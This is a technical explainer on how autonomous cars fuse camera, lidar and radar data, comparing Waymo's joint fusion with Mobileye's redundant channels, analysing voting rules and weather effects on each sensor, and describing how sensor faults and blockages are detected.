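Engineers classify fusion by how much each sensor's data are processed before they are combined. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data, for example by giving each lidar point the color of the matching camera pixel, and one detector then searches the result for objects. In middle fusion, each sensor has an encoder, a neural network that turns raw data into features (numbers that describe patterns such as edges and shapes), and the software combines the features before it looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their lists of objects.

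| | What the software combines | What happens if one sensor drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Raw data | The detector receives input unlike its training data; if the lidar fails, there are no points left to color |
| Middle | Features from each encoder | Some features go missing; the shared network copes only if its training included such gaps |
| Late | Finished lists of objects | The other lists stay intact; the car loses only what that sensor alone could supply |

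Late fusion handles the loss of a sensor best, but it discards weak evidence. In the example of the mostly empty road, each of three sensors alone gives an 8% probability of an obstacle. If each detector lists only objects that are more likely than not to be there, the fusion program receives three empty lists and reports a clear road, even though the combined evidence gives an 88% probability of an obstacle.

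Gosala and colleagues chose late fusion so that the race car could survive the failure of any one sensor. They object that most fusion methods improve accuracy without providing redundancy, since losing the camera may also mean losing all information about color or type. The car needed the cones' colors to tell the left edge of the track from the right, so the lidar had to infer color too. The blue and yellow cones have different stripes, which return laser light in different patterns. A small network could tell these patterns apart up to 5 meters away, beyond which the points were too sparse. The method depends on standardized cones, and no similar method would reveal the color of a traffic light.

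### Learned fusion on a shared grid

Middle fusion has to reconcile the camera's flat image with the lidar's points in three-dimensional space. *BEVFusion* (2022) converts the features from both into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground around the car seen from above. Lidar features go straight into the right cells because the lidar has measured their positions. For each part of the camera image, a network estimates how likely each possible distance is and spreads the features over the cells along that line of sight. Another network processes the combined grid, and separate output stages use the result for tasks such as locating vehicles or mapping lanes.

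The grid keeps the camera's dense detail, most of which is lost when software attaches pixels to the much sparser lidar points. On a measure of how well the predicted map overlaps the true one, BEVFusion scored 6% higher than camera-only models and 13.6% higher than lidar-only models. These figures describe average accuracy with both sensors working, so they don't show how the network would perform with one missing.

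Engineers can prepare a network for missing sensors by blanking sensor inputs at random during training. If they blank each of three sensors in 20% of the examples, independently of the others, about half the examples still include all three, and the rest train the network on every smaller combination. A marker indicates which inputs are missing, so that the network does not treat a blank camera image as an empty street. This training may reduce accuracy somewhat when all the sensors work. It is also poor preparation for harder faults, such as a half-covered lens or an interfering radar, which produce data that look valid.

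Removing sensors may also solve a problem that *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* calls shortcut learning. Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who wrote the paper, are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. In their toy model with a yes-or-no answer, the lidar and radar inputs each give the answer directly, apart from a small error probability ε. The camera input is equally reliable, but its answer is encoded in the product of three numbers, a pattern that takes much longer to learn.

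If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the sensors together stays at an error of ε until training has lasted T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera alone. If ε is one in a thousand, that is a thousand times as long. This is probably because the network quickly learns to use the lidar and radar, then gets almost every example right and has little left to learn from the camera.

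The model is artificial, and Mobileye sells the alternative to joint training. The theorem is still a good warning that a network with three sensors can rely on only two of them. But it applies only to the simplest form of joint training. When engineers blank out the lidar and radar inputs during training, the network can succeed only by learning to use the camera.

### Waymo's joint encoder

Waymo uses joint fusion. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. Its output includes objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode details the labels don't capture. A second component, the Driving VLM (a vision-language model, which processes images and text), uses camera data and was trained with Google's Gemini. It helps the car handle rare scenes.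 For example, it can prompt the car to take another route if a vehicle is burning beside an otherwise clear lane.

Both components feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. The full models are too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones with the same structure to imitate them.

Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a talk in August 2026 that the company's three kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other." Each kind has its own encoder, and Dolgov called the fused view vastly superior to that of any one sensor.

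The remark is compatible with Waymo's own description of its sensors as redundant. Every sensor contributes all the time, but the car does not necessarily need all of them to keep driving. In the same talk, Dolgov showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. According to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, the branch blocked a camera, and the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Joint fusion can therefore keep working when a sensor is blocked, but one success that the company chose to present does not show how often it does.

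The design nevertheless has shared parts. If the Sensor Fusion Encoder or the World Decoder produces an error, the car will have the wrong description even if all three kinds of sensor are working perfectly. If the cameras fail, the Driving VLM also loses its input.

### Mobileye's separate channels

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a system with two channels, one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. Each channel builds a full model of the surroundings, and the company has built a development car that can drive on either channel alone. In a 2022 announcement, Mobileye described the channels as backups to each other rather than complements, which is almost the reverse of Dolgov's remark.

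Weast argues for this design in a position paper. A single fused channel depends on data from every sensor, so mud on a lens, or metal plates in the road that interfere with the radar, may disrupt the whole channel. With two complete channels, the car can keep driving on the other one. Weast was a vice president at Mobileye, so the paper is partly a case for the company's own product.

Mobileye estimates that validating each software update would take hundreds of millions of hours of data with early fusion, compared with tens of thousands for separate channels. That reduction depends on the channels being independent, which is hard to establish for two networks from one company, and harder still if the channels use the same map or computer. Shashua also argues that a car with early fusion would have to stop driving immediately after a failure. The Waymo with the branch is a counterexample,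 although his claim may hold for networks that were never trained with a missing sensor.

Separate channels also waste information. Suppose three channels give probabilities of 99.9%, 45% and 45% that there is an obstacle. A majority vote would treat the road as clear, by two to one. Multiplying the odds gives a probability of just over 99.8% that there is an obstacle, assuming even prior odds and independent channels. Neither radar nor lidar measures the color of a traffic light, so Mobileye's statement that both its channels sense all elements of the environment cannot be literally true.

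The design has changed somewhat since 2020. The 2024 presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz treats camera, radar and lidar as three systems to be trained separately and combined late. Mobileye (2026) still lists sensor redundancy among the components of Mobileye Drive, its Level 4 system, and reports that more than 60% of the vehicles with permits for Level 4 testing in Germany use it. According to Mobileye, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 in March 2026. In June, Popa (2026) reported in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that the company planned to run its own taxis in an American city. The permits, the recommendation and the planned service do not measure how independent the channels are.

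Waymo has the stronger record, with more than 200 million driverless miles. This is evidence that a jointly fused system can drive well, but it does not establish that joint fusion is better than separate channels, because Waymo's maps, training, operations and choice of roads also affect its record. In principle, joint fusion makes better use of the data in ordinary driving, while separate channels protect better against a mistake in the fusion itself.

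*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs a main perception path made of AI models with a fallback path that uses none. This is meant to keep perception working in scenes unlike anything in the training data, which could cause several neural networks to fail at once even if each used a different sensor.

### Voting, and why needless braking is dangerous

Separate channels will sometimes disagree, so the car needs a rule for how to act when they do. Let m be the probability that a channel misses an obstacle and f the probability that it gives a false alarm when the road is clear. If the channels are independent and both probabilities are small, the common rules give the results below. The numbers assume that m and f are both 10⁻⁴ and that the car makes ten decisions a second, nearly all of them when the road is clear.

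| Brake if an obstacle is reported by | Probability of a miss | Probability of a false alarm | False alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single channel | m = 10⁻⁴ | f = 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 per hour |
| Either of two | m² = 10⁻⁸ | about 2f = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 per hour |
| Both of two | about 2m = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | f² = 10⁻⁸ | One in 2,800 hours |
| Two of three | about 3m² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3f² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ | One in 930 hours |

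With two channels, a rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other. The "either" rule is excellent at finding obstacles but would make this car brake unnecessarily every eight minutes. A third channel can reduce both kinds of error. Software can also remove brief false alarms by waiting until a detection persists for three consecutive decisions, but at 30 meters per second the car travels another 6 meters while it waits.

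Weast treats false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, because needless braking will not cause a crash if other drivers keep a safe distance. Weast also notes that human drivers often follow too closely. Suppose a driverless car traveling at 30 meters per second brakes at 8 meters per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver 30 meters behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first at a relative speed of 12 meters per second, or 27 miles per hour. A needless stop is far less dangerous at low speed, which is one reason for a car with poor sensor data to slow down.

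In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua propose the two-of-three rule because they treat needless hard braking as a hazard. They allow for some dependence between channels by assuming that any two fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. If each channel's probability of each kind of error, a miss or a false alarm, is at most p, then the combined system's probability of each is at most 3cp², and its probability of either is at most 6cp². They aim for fewer than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. With c near 1, they calculate that showing a system meets this target takes on the order of 100,000 test examples per channel instead of a billion.

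The result depends on c. In the fog example with two equally weak sensors, c was about 80, which requires each channel to be about nine times more reliable to reach the same target. The argument for expecting a small c is that bad weather can cause different errors in different sensors. Fog may make a camera miss a car while it makes a lidar report objects that are not there, and the vote counts misses and false alarms separately. This argument is good for light fog, but in fog thick enough to block the lidar's echoes, both sensors miss the car.

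The two-of-three rule also becomes much weaker when one channel drops out, because the remaining two must use either the "either" or the "both" rule. In the table's example, the "either" rule raises false alarms from one in 930 hours to about seven an hour, and the "both" rule makes misses nearly 7,000 times more likely. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) finds a similar trade-off in the hardware. It compares arrangements of three sensors and three processors, and the least reliable were those that needed all three processors and either two or three sensors to work. Arrangements that could run on any one unit could not use disagreement between units to find a faulty one, so two of three was the best choice for both sensors and processors.

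Voting works for yes-or-no questions, but much of driving is choosing a path. If one channel proposes passing an obstacle on the left, another on the right and a third stopping, there is no majority, and averaging the left and right paths would send the vehicle into the obstacle. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also concludes that majority voting does not suit redundant driving channels.

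Mobileye describes a scheme with three systems, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian checks whether it is safe, and the car switches to the Fallback's path if the Guardian rejects it. If the Primary fails, the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback takes over. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good path, the Fallback supplies another. If only the Fallback fails, the car never uses it. A wrong result therefore takes at least two failures. If the three systems fail independently, each with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is of the order of ε², as with a majority vote.

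BMW combines joint fusion with voting in its Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a main channel that fuses data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Each sensor channel separately produces its own safety constraint, and if the car violates two or more, the system switches to a safe fallback path. The car gets the accuracy of joint fusion in ordinary driving, and a mistake in the fused description does not disable the constraint check. The check depends on the same physical sensors, so it offers no protection when the weather blinds two of them.

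## What rain, fog, snow and dust do to each sensor

How often the weather blinds two kinds of sensor at once depends largely on the size of the particles in the air. Fog droplets are typically about a hundredth of a millimeter across, more than ten times the wavelength of visible light or a lidar's infrared beam, so fog scatters both. A car radar's waves are nearly 4 millimeters long and pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops, at a millimeter or more, are big enough to scatter radar as well, but there are far fewer of them per cubic meter of air than fog droplets.

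### Contrast, echoes and clutter

Droplets between a camera and a dark car scatter some of the car's light away from the lens and scatter daylight into it, so the picture fades toward an even gray. The contrast between the car and its background falls as exp(−αd), where d is the distance and α is the attenuation coefficient, roughly the fraction of light that each meter of air removes. Meteorologists describe fog by its visibility V, the distance over which 5% of a beam of light gets through. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, α = 3/V. If visibility is 50 meters, α is 0.06 per meter, and a car keeps 22% of its contrast at 25 meters and 5% at 50 meters. A camera with more pixels helps little, because the extra pixels record the same gray.

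A lidar's light has to cross the fog twice. According to the model in Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, the power received from an object at distance R is proportional to

exp(−2αR) / R²

The R² term accounts for the echo weakening with distance even in clear air, and the exponential accounts for the fog. If visibility is 50 meters, an object 50 meters away returns exp(−6), or about 0.25%, of its clear-air signal. At 25 meters it returns 5%, and at 10 meters 30%.

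A stronger laser helps very little in fog because the loss is exponential. Suppose a lidar can detect an object at up to 120 meters in clear air. In fog with 40 meters of visibility, the formula gives a range of about 22 meters. Doubling the laser's power would add 50 meters in clear air but only 3 meters in the fog.

Fog also returns an echo, called backscatter, which is strongest close to the car. If it is stronger than the echo from a solid object, the lidar may report a point in the fog a few meters ahead instead of the object. Hahner and colleagues found that these phantom points are concentrated where the beam hits nothing solid nearby. In one foggy scene, they filled the side of the road that had open space behind a guardrail and were absent on the side with a hill. Phantom points are therefore likely on an open road ahead, where a false alarm leads to needless braking.

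Engineers give radar's losses in decibels, where 10 decibels is a tenfold loss. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, puts the loss for 77-gigahertz radar at about 10 decibels per kilometer in heavy rain of 25 millimeters an hour. At that rate, the signal loses 1 decibel on the round trip to an object 50 meters away, leaving 79% of the clear-air echo. A radar that could just detect an object at 200 meters in clear air would still detect it at about 165. Fog with 50 meters of visibility weakens the signal even less, by less than 2 decibels per kilometer according to the coefficients in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024). In that fog, an object 50 meters away returns 96% of its clear-air signal to the radar, compared with 0.25% to the lidar.

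Bad weather degrades radar mostly through clutter (unwanted echoes from raindrops) and water on the sensor's cover. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water can focus the waves in unintended ways, but a layer of ice has no effect.

### Fog

Measurements of lidar in dense fog agree well with the formula. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) describes tests of four car lidars in a French chamber that can hold fog at a chosen density, where a person moved reflective panels toward and away from the sensors. When visibility was below 40 meters, the lidars could detect even the most reflective panel only at distances well under 25 meters. Real objects may be harder to detect, because the panels always faced the sensors and had a film of water that made them shinier. A car braking firmly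 from 30 meters per second needs 90 meters to stop, so a car relying on these lidars in such fog would have to drive far more slowly.

A longer infrared wavelength would not avoid the loss. Bijelic and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which attenuation hardly varied between 600 and 1,500 nanometers once visibility fell below 500 meters. In their own fog chamber, small droplets disturbed the lidars more than large ones when visibility was around 13 meters, but not in thinner fog. Because droplet size can matter, *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticizes simulations that calculate backscatter from visibility alone.

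Some of the missing echoes may be recoverable, because commercial lidars typically keep the two or three strongest peaks in each returning signal and discard the rest. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, recorded the whole signal from their own lidar while a fog machine blew patches of fog in front of cars parked 10 to 20 meters away. In the hardest recordings, where the cars' echoes had less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the correct echo was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at a car, compared with 65.8% in moderate fog. Even in the thinnest fog, about a fifth of the beams lacked the correct echo among their two strongest peaks, so fog does not explain every loss. The recordings are meant for testing software that searches the full signal, but the researchers do not yet report how much such software can recover.

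Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a camera, lidar and radar together. They drove a white Audi toward a fixed stand in a hall filled with fog so thick that visibility was about 8 meters. The image detector's confidence approached its dry-weather level only when the car was close. In the same fog, the number of lidar points from the ground fell from about 14,000 to 2,000, while the radar returned only slightly fewer points from the car than in dry air. In very dense fog, a car with all three sensors may therefore have only radar to detect anything more than a few meters away, and radar measures direction poorly.

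Most fog is much thinner than this. Waymo's *A fog blog* describes 500 meters of visibility as very foggy and says 1,300 meters does not look foggy. At 500 meters of visibility, the lidar signal from an object 100 meters away is still 30% as strong as in clear air, and the lidar with a 120-meter range in clear air would reach about 76 meters. Waymo also says fog can leave droplets on the sensors, which its vehicles remove with wipers and puffs of air.

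### Rain

Sources disagree about whether rain weakens lidar or radar more. In rain of 25 millimeters an hour, the coefficients that Weihmayr and colleagues use give a loss of about 9 decibels per kilometer for lidar and 11 for radar. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also calculates a greater loss for radar, though both losses are small. But the 2021 survey puts lidar's loss at about 35 decibels per kilometer. A common fog formula gives a similar loss at 500 meters of visibility, so the survey probably treats the rain as fog. The lower figures seem more plausible.

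Attenuation is only a small part of rain's effect on lidar. When Sezgin and colleagues turned on artificial rain, the number of lidar points from the ground fell from 14,000 to about 8,000. Over the roughly 20-meter test area, attenuation should weaken the signal by less than 1 decibel. The researchers attribute the loss to puddles, which reflect the beam away from the car like a mirror. The lidar also detected raindrops close to the sensor.

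The radar detected the Audi in every test, but it also detected rain up to 5 meters away at 16 millimeters an hour and up to 11 meters away at 98 millimeters an hour. Sezgin and colleagues call 16 millimeters an hour light rain, but it is heavy by ordinary weather standards. Falling drops move at a range of speeds, which helps software separate them from stationary objects. Separating them from a nearby car is harder when the car slows to a similar speed. The radar returned the fewest points from the Audi in the heaviest rain, possibly because of water on the radar's cover.

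Clutter can also make radar data look better than they are. In the heaviest rain, Weihmayr and colleagues counted more radar points than they expected on a pedestrian dummy up to 15 meters away, and they attribute the extra points to the rain. In simulations described in the 2021 survey, clutter does the most harm when the object has a weak echo, as a pedestrian does.

Darkness impaired camera detection more than rain did. Even the lighter rain changed the sharpness of the picture, but by day the detector still recognized the approaching car. At night it often missed the car, although nearly half of its training images showed night scenes. The hall was completely dark apart from the car's own lights, so detection would be easier on a street with lamps.

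### Road spray

Tires throw up spray from any sufficiently wet road, even after rain has stopped. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, estimate that roads in northern America and Europe are wet enough for this about 100 times a year, compared with 12 occurrences of dense fog and 5 of heavy rain. The researchers, most of whom worked for Mercedes-Benz, fitted a car with nozzles that produced a repeatable plume, then had it overtake and cut in front of a test car.

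When a car going 70 kilometers per hour overtook the test car going 60, spray blocked the camera for 3 to 4 seconds even with the wipers at full speed, and the test car covered 50 to 67 meters in that time. With the test car at 80 and the other at 100, the overtaking car pulled away faster and the blockage lasted about 1 second. These times are approximate because an observer judged them by asking whether a person could have steered safely from the pictures. The software recognized the overtaking car well by day but often missed it at night at distances of 8 to 16 meters. In a separate test with parked cars, lit brake lights at night made recognition almost impossible because the spray scattered their glare.

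The plume also produced a tail of false lidar points, 13.5 meters long at 60 kilometers per hour and 22 meters at 100. The detector mistook clusters of these points for vehicles. One of the two lidars spins its entire housing, which flings the water off, and it kept detecting the car in front. The other had no cleaning system. Its point count fell from 2,015 to 128 in fine spray with the cars parked 10 meters apart. It reported few false vehicles, but only because it detected little of anything. The radar detected the car in front throughout, though the researchers tested only one radar and judged it by eye.

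Earlier tests with real traffic found similar problems. *All Weather Perception* (2016) describes a driverless car whose lidar software tracked dozens of phantom objects in snow stirred up by other vehicles, while its radar was unaffected. In *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a collection of recordings made behind a car or van on wet surfaces at 50 to 130 kilometers per hour, the wipers hide parts of the camera's view, and sunlight reflected off the wet surface can overexpose the part of the image that contains the vehicle ahead. Waymo says it redesigned how its newest lidar illuminates a scene and processes the data, partly to penetrate heavy spray on freeways, but gives no figures.

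### Falling snow

Snow weakens radar signals less than rain does, because ice affects radio waves less than liquid water does. The 2021 survey estimates a radar signal loss of about 6 decibels per kilometer in snowfall heavy enough to cut visibility below 100 meters. Snow affects lidar and cameras more, because flakes hide the objects behind them and reflect light back to the sensor.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection unexpectedly improved as snowfall got heavier in two sets of winter recordings, one from Michigan and one from Canada. All five detectors they tested scored higher in the heavier snow, even though snowflakes accounted for up to 28% of the lidar points in a frame in the Michigan data.

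To find out why scores rose with snowfall, Yang and Bos used software to delete the flakes from the data. In the Michigan recordings, this raised scores by an average of 6.7 percentage points, so the flakes had interfered with detection, but scores still rose with snowfall. In the Canadian recordings, deleting the flakes made almost no difference. The better explanation was that the cars in the heavy-snow recordings had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car adds points by making the car bigger and covering its shiny paint with a surface that scatters light in all directions, but they have not tested this.

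Scores from different kinds of weather probably also reflect differences in the cars and the roads, so they don't show that snow helps lidar. An earlier study cited in the same paper reported drops of up to 50% in vehicle detection in heavy snow, though it combined data from several lidar models, which may account for part of the drop.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow and says the system can distinguish snow, slush and ice on the road, but it gives no detection rates.

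### Dust and sandstorms

Dust is the least studied of these conditions. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) calls research on dust's effects on car lidars immature, and warns that airborne particles can make software report nonexistent obstacles. Radar is again the least affected.

Phoenix, where Waymo has driven for years, has dust storms called haboobs. Waymo (2016) said that the safest response to one was to pull over and wait. Waymo (2019) said it was designing the system to use radar and lidar to detect other road users in a haboob. The company now says that its cars navigate sandstorms. In his August 2026 talk, Dolgov showed a scene from a Phoenix dust storm. Electrek reports that the camera showed almost nothing, while the lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside.

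It is physically plausible for lidar to detect a pedestrian that a camera misses in dust. Each camera pixel adds up all the light arriving from one direction, so the glow of sunlit dust can hide a pedestrian behind it. A lidar separates echoes by arrival time, and the pedestrian's echo arrives after those from the nearer dust. But lidar can detect the pedestrian only if enough of its light gets through the dust. Bijelic and colleagues cite field tests in which lasers detected the dust cloud and missed the obstacles behind it. Dolgov's example is one scene that the company chose, without a measured visibility or distance, so it shows only that lidar can outperform a camera in some dust.

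### Fused detectors in real bad weather

*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), by Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, began a line of research on how bad weather affects detectors that combine several sensors. The researchers drove 10,000 kilometers through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in winter with cameras, lidar, radar and infrared cameras. They argued that existing fusion methods assumed every sensor would show the same objects, whereas weather often ruins one sensor's data and leaves another's intact. A fused detector can then do worse than a single good sensor.

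Severe weather is too rare to provide much training data. By one estimate, thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. One research team therefore trained its fusion network only on clear weather and had it weight each region of the data by its entropy, a measure of how much the values vary. An image patch that fog has turned evenly gray has low entropy and gets little weight. On hard scenes, the network outperformed other fusion methods by more than 8 points of average precision.

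Average precision is the usual score for a detector. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector reports. Reporting doubtful cars as well raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a perfect detector scores 100.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used this score on K-Radar, a collection of 58 recordings with camera, lidar and radar data from seven kinds of weather, including fog, sleet and heavy snow. They used about 17,500 samples for training and as many for testing. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true outlines of the car, seen from above, shared at least half of the total area they covered. An outline displaced forward by a third of a car's length would just pass.

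Adding lidar to a camera–radar detector raised its average precision across all weather from 41.5 to 66.4, and adding it to a second one raised precision from 46.7 to 64.9. Lidar is therefore worth having in bad weather, despite its losses in fog.

Adding a camera was less straightforward. Park and colleagues started with two detectors that use lidar and radar, called L4DR and 3D-LRF, and sorted the recordings by how much of the camera image the weather had obscured:

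| Detector | Clear image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, lidar and radar only | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR with camera | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR with camera and gating | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, lidar and radar only | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and gating | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

The camera helped both detectors when its image was clear but made both worse when the image was fully obscured, with 3D-LRF losing a third of its score. The lidar and radar data had not changed, so the useless camera data must have corrupted the result. This happened even though the training data included obscured images.

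Park and colleagues propose gating as a remedy. A small network uses the camera's features to assign each location in the image a reliability r between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the features there by 0.2 + 0.8r before combining them with the lidar and radar data, so fully reliable features pass unchanged and completely unreliable ones keep a fifth of their strength. This removed nearly all of the loss in the fully obscured recordings. In the partly obscured ones, both detectors did better than with lidar and radar alone, presumably because they could use the clear parts of the image.

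The network has to learn what a reliable image looks like. The researchers labeled whole recordings as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured, and trained the system to compare camera features with lidar and radar features from the same place, treating agreement as evidence that the camera was working there. Once trained, the network needs only the camera to estimate reliability. A badly trained gate can make detection worse. When the researchers left out this supervision and trained the gate only through the task of detecting cars, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 without a gate to 76.4 with one. With the full method it rose to 82.0.

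Gating can recover only what the other sensors still detect, and bad weather degrades them too. Using only lidar and radar, L4DR scored 76.8 in normal weather but 53.8 in heavy snow, where adding the gated camera raised the score only to 60.4. Even without the camera, L4DR scored 18 points lower in the fully obscured recordings than in the clear ones, and this kind of correlation between sensors undermines the product rule.

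The exact size of these drops is uncertain. L4DR scored 89.7 in fog, well above its score in normal weather, probably because the foggy recordings contained easier scenes. Yang and Bos found the same problem with snow. Comparisons between detectors on the same recordings are more reliable, but only 9 of the 58 recordings had a fully obscured image, so a difference of 3 or 4 points on those 9 could be partly chance.

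The experiments also covered only sedans, within a strip 72 meters long and less than 13 meters wide. A pedestrian returns a weaker radar echo and fewer lidar points than a sedan. The detectors are research models, and the gated version of L4DR processed about four frames a second on a desktop graphics card. A car at 30 meters per second travels 7 meters between frames. Park and colleagues leave a similar reliability estimate for lidar and radar to future work, although a car depends on these sensors once its cameras are useless.

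## How the car finds out that a sensor is faulty or blinded

A fusion network can learn to give a useless camera little weight, but the rest of the system still needs a diagnosis to choose the right remedy. A wiper can clear mud and a restart can fix crashed software, but neither helps if a pothole has knocked the lidar out of line. Possenti and colleagues criticize most fault-tolerant fusion for masking the damage without identifying the faulty sensor.

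### What can go wrong

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by cause. They also provide software that adds the symptoms of each fault to recorded data.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the data | Routines (camera, lidar, radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A lidar's laser loses power with age | Distant objects return no points | 15, 8, 3 |
| Environmental | Mud sticks to a sensor's window | Blind patch | 13, 10, 11 |
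| Calibration | A jolt turns the lidar in its mount | All points displaced, none missing | 4, 2, 3 |
| Software | The camera's driver program crashes | The last picture repeats | 6, 4, 6 |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses | Scattered light that changes with the moisture | 3, 3, 3 |

The toolkit has 94 routines for adding faults to sensor recordings: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Most of the faults come in four strengths, from mild to extreme, and some can worsen over time, as an aging laser would. The toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault, its strength and the affected part of the sensor. A developer can run a fault detector on the altered recordings and measure how many faults it finds and how soon.

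Possenti and colleagues have not yet run such a test. They show sample frames of the faults but report no detection rates. The fault strengths are mostly educated guesses, so a "severe" crack does not correspond to any measured crack. The toolkit also lacks data on how often each fault occurs on the road and, apart from the combined faults, never puts two in the same frame. The researchers advise treating its results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures.

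### Self-tests and heartbeats

The simplest checks run inside the sensor. Its electronics measure quantities such as temperature, supply voltage and motor speed, and raise an alarm if one leaves its allowed range. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a paper on lidar security, lists the self-diagnosis functions of one lidar, including a self-test at power-on and a watchdog with a 10-millisecond limit. A watchdog is a timer that the sensor's program must keep resetting. If the program hangs, the timer runs out and triggers the alarm.

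The car's main computer can monitor each sensor through a heartbeat, a regular message with a counter and a time stamp. A late message, a repeated number or a gap in the sequence points to a fault. If a lidar sends ten frames a second and the limit is three missing frames, the computer raises an alarm after about 0.3 seconds.

A heartbeat shows only that the sender is running. A camera covered in mud still sends normal heartbeats. A camera whose driver program has frozen may do the same if another program keeps attaching the current time to the last picture. Comparing successive pictures catches the frozen camera, because random pixel noise makes any two newly captured frames differ even when nothing in the scene moves.

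Late data are harder to detect if the clock that timestamps them is also wrong. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of up to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar. If a car is approaching a stopped truck at 30 meters per second, a lidar frame that is 0.8 seconds old shows the truck 24 meters farther away than it is.

### Signs of blockage

A muddy sensor passes its self-tests because nothing in it has broken, so the car has to detect the mud from the sensor's data. The parts of a camera image covered by mud or a film of water lack the fine edges that roads and buildings produce. Software can measure the contrast between neighboring pixels and raise an alarm if it stays below a limit for several frames. When a lidar is muddy, points go missing in one direction and its window returns strong echoes.

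The lidar described in *PhantomLiDAR* raises an alarm if something blocks more than 30% of its window. It checks every 100 milliseconds and needs three positive results in a row, which filters out brief disturbances. Dirt covering 10% of the window would not trigger the alarm, but in a view 120 degrees wide it can hide a wedge of 12 degrees, which is more than 10 meters across at a distance of 50 meters.

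A lower limit would cause more false alarms, because a clear sky or the side of a white truck also has little texture. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, chose to keep false alarms rare in a monitor for surveillance cameras. The monitor raised none in 9.09 hours of normal footage, but this shows only that the rate is below about one every three hours, at 95% confidence. On one set of test videos, it detected 67% of the lens coverings within its intended scope but only 1.6% of those outside it. Ma and colleagues also show that, with the wrong settings, a rule for ignoring rapid brightness changes can make one of the monitor's alarms impossible to trigger. The problem is harder for a camera on a moving car, because its whole scene changes continually.

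Neural networks can learn to recognize subtler signs of dirt on a camera. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares networks that classify whole tiles of an image with networks that classify each pixel. Classifying each pixel shows more precisely which parts of the image are still usable. The training labels are uncertain, though, because people disagree about how badly the same dirt obscures the view, so any threshold based on those labels is uncertain too.

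*VALISENS* (2025) describes a network that sorts raw camera images by type of fault, including dirt, ice, fogging and defects in the image chip. It also reports that an object detector's average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened in two steps, where a perfect detector would score 1. In the first accelerated aging tests, repeatedly heating and cooling the camera caused no significant loss of sharpness or calibration. This early result is mildly reassuring about slow optical decay.

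All these methods detect a fault only if it degrades the image. They miss a camera that has turned by a degree in its mount, because its images are still clear.

### Cleaning the sensors and estimating the weather

The car can remove some blockages itself. Waymo uses wipers, air jets and water-repellent films, and shapes the sensor housings so that passing air keeps droplets off. Heating helps with ice and condensation, which air jets may not remove.

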